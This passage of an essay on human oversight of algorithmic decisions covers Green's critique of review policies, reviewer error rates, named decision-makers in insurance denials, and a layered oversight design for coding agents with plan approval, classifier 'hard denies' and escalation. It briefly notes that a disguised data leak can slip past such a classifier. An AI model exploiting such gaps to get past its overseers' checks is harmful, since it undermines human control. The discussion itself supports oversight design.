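A legal requirement for human review doesn't ensure that the review is good. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the policies share two flaws.

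Green identifies two problems with requiring human oversight. The first is that people can't provide it reliably. For example, police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. The second is that the appearance of protection helps agencies adopt poor systems and blame front-line staff when those systems fail. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong match, the police chief blamed the investigation, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to deploy the system.

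Even two reviewers could not make up for such a high error rate. Of every 1,000 matches the system produces, 960 are wrong. Suppose each reviewer stops 60% of wrong matches, judges independently and never rejects a right one. About 154 wrong matches would pass both reviews, along with the 40 right ones, so roughly four in five verified matches would still be wrong. The result would be worse if the second reviewer tended to trust the first.

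Empty reviews are also hard to detect. Green notes that some official guidance would treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This would penalise accurate systems, since a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless.

Green's evidence mostly concerns people who check an algorithm's answer. Double reading in breast screening works better, but the second radiologist reads the image rather than checking a machine's answer. Green says that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment has a similar aim, though a signature can't prove that the director exercised any.

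He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Before relying on its reviewers, a company could similarly measure how many harmful actions they stop.

The reply to Green is that a named decision-maker can help the person affected even if human review catches few errors. In California, an insurer's written denial to a doctor must include the responsible clinician's name and direct telephone number. The insurer must also explain its reasons and how the patient can file a grievance. Washington requires disclosure of the reviewing clinician's credentials and specialties, so a patient refused heart surgery can find out whether a heart specialist was involved. The patient's doctor can then call with a missing test result or challenge the reviewer's expertise.

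That contact is useful only if the named person can change the outcome. According to *Administrative Requirements*, a guide from the Washington State Medical Association, a denial must include the phone number of someone with the authority to approve. A reviewer without that authority, or without time to use it, is there mainly to take the blame. Green also points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a human review, and that the harm may happen before they get one. The right to appeal therefore adds to a check before the decision but doesn't replace it.

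### Combining gates with escalation

An organisation can keep fixed human approval for the functions that escalation would not serve, and use escalation for everything else. For coding agents, this design could have three parts.

| Part | Example | What it preserves | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on the plan | Developer approves the steps for fixing a test | Authority for the task, and knowledge of what the agent will do | Harmful actions that the plan doesn't reveal |
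| Category that no classifier may approve | Sending private code outside the company | Authority and responsibility, whatever the confidence | Actions that the classifier fails to recognise |
| Escalation for the rest | Agent asks which of two packages to install | Some of the error-catching, with fewer reviews | Confident mistakes |

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, so asking them to approve a plan at least gets their attention. But approving a goal doesn't approve every way of reaching it. A manager who agrees to "give the new hire access to billing" hasn't agreed to full control of the cloud account. The agent should ask again if it needs more authority than the user approved in the plan.

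Anthropic calls its reserved categories "hard denies". A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Running it personally makes responsibility clearer than clicking "approve" would. An organisation can also add categories that stay blocked even when its own users request the action, which keeps the authority with the organisation. The classifier still has to recognise the action, so a disguised leak may get through, and denying the agent access to the most sensitive data is safer.

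Requiring human approval for denials could be useful outside health insurance too. Suppose a shop lets an agent grant small refunds by itself. Every refusal and every refund above $500 goes to a named employee, and the agent escalates small refunds it is unsure about. Of 1,000 requests, the agent grants 900 alone and sends people 60 refusals, 10 large refunds and 30 doubtful small ones. Improving the agent's confidence estimates could remove at most the 30 doubtful cases from human review, because the shop would want a person to decide the other 70 however sure the agent was.
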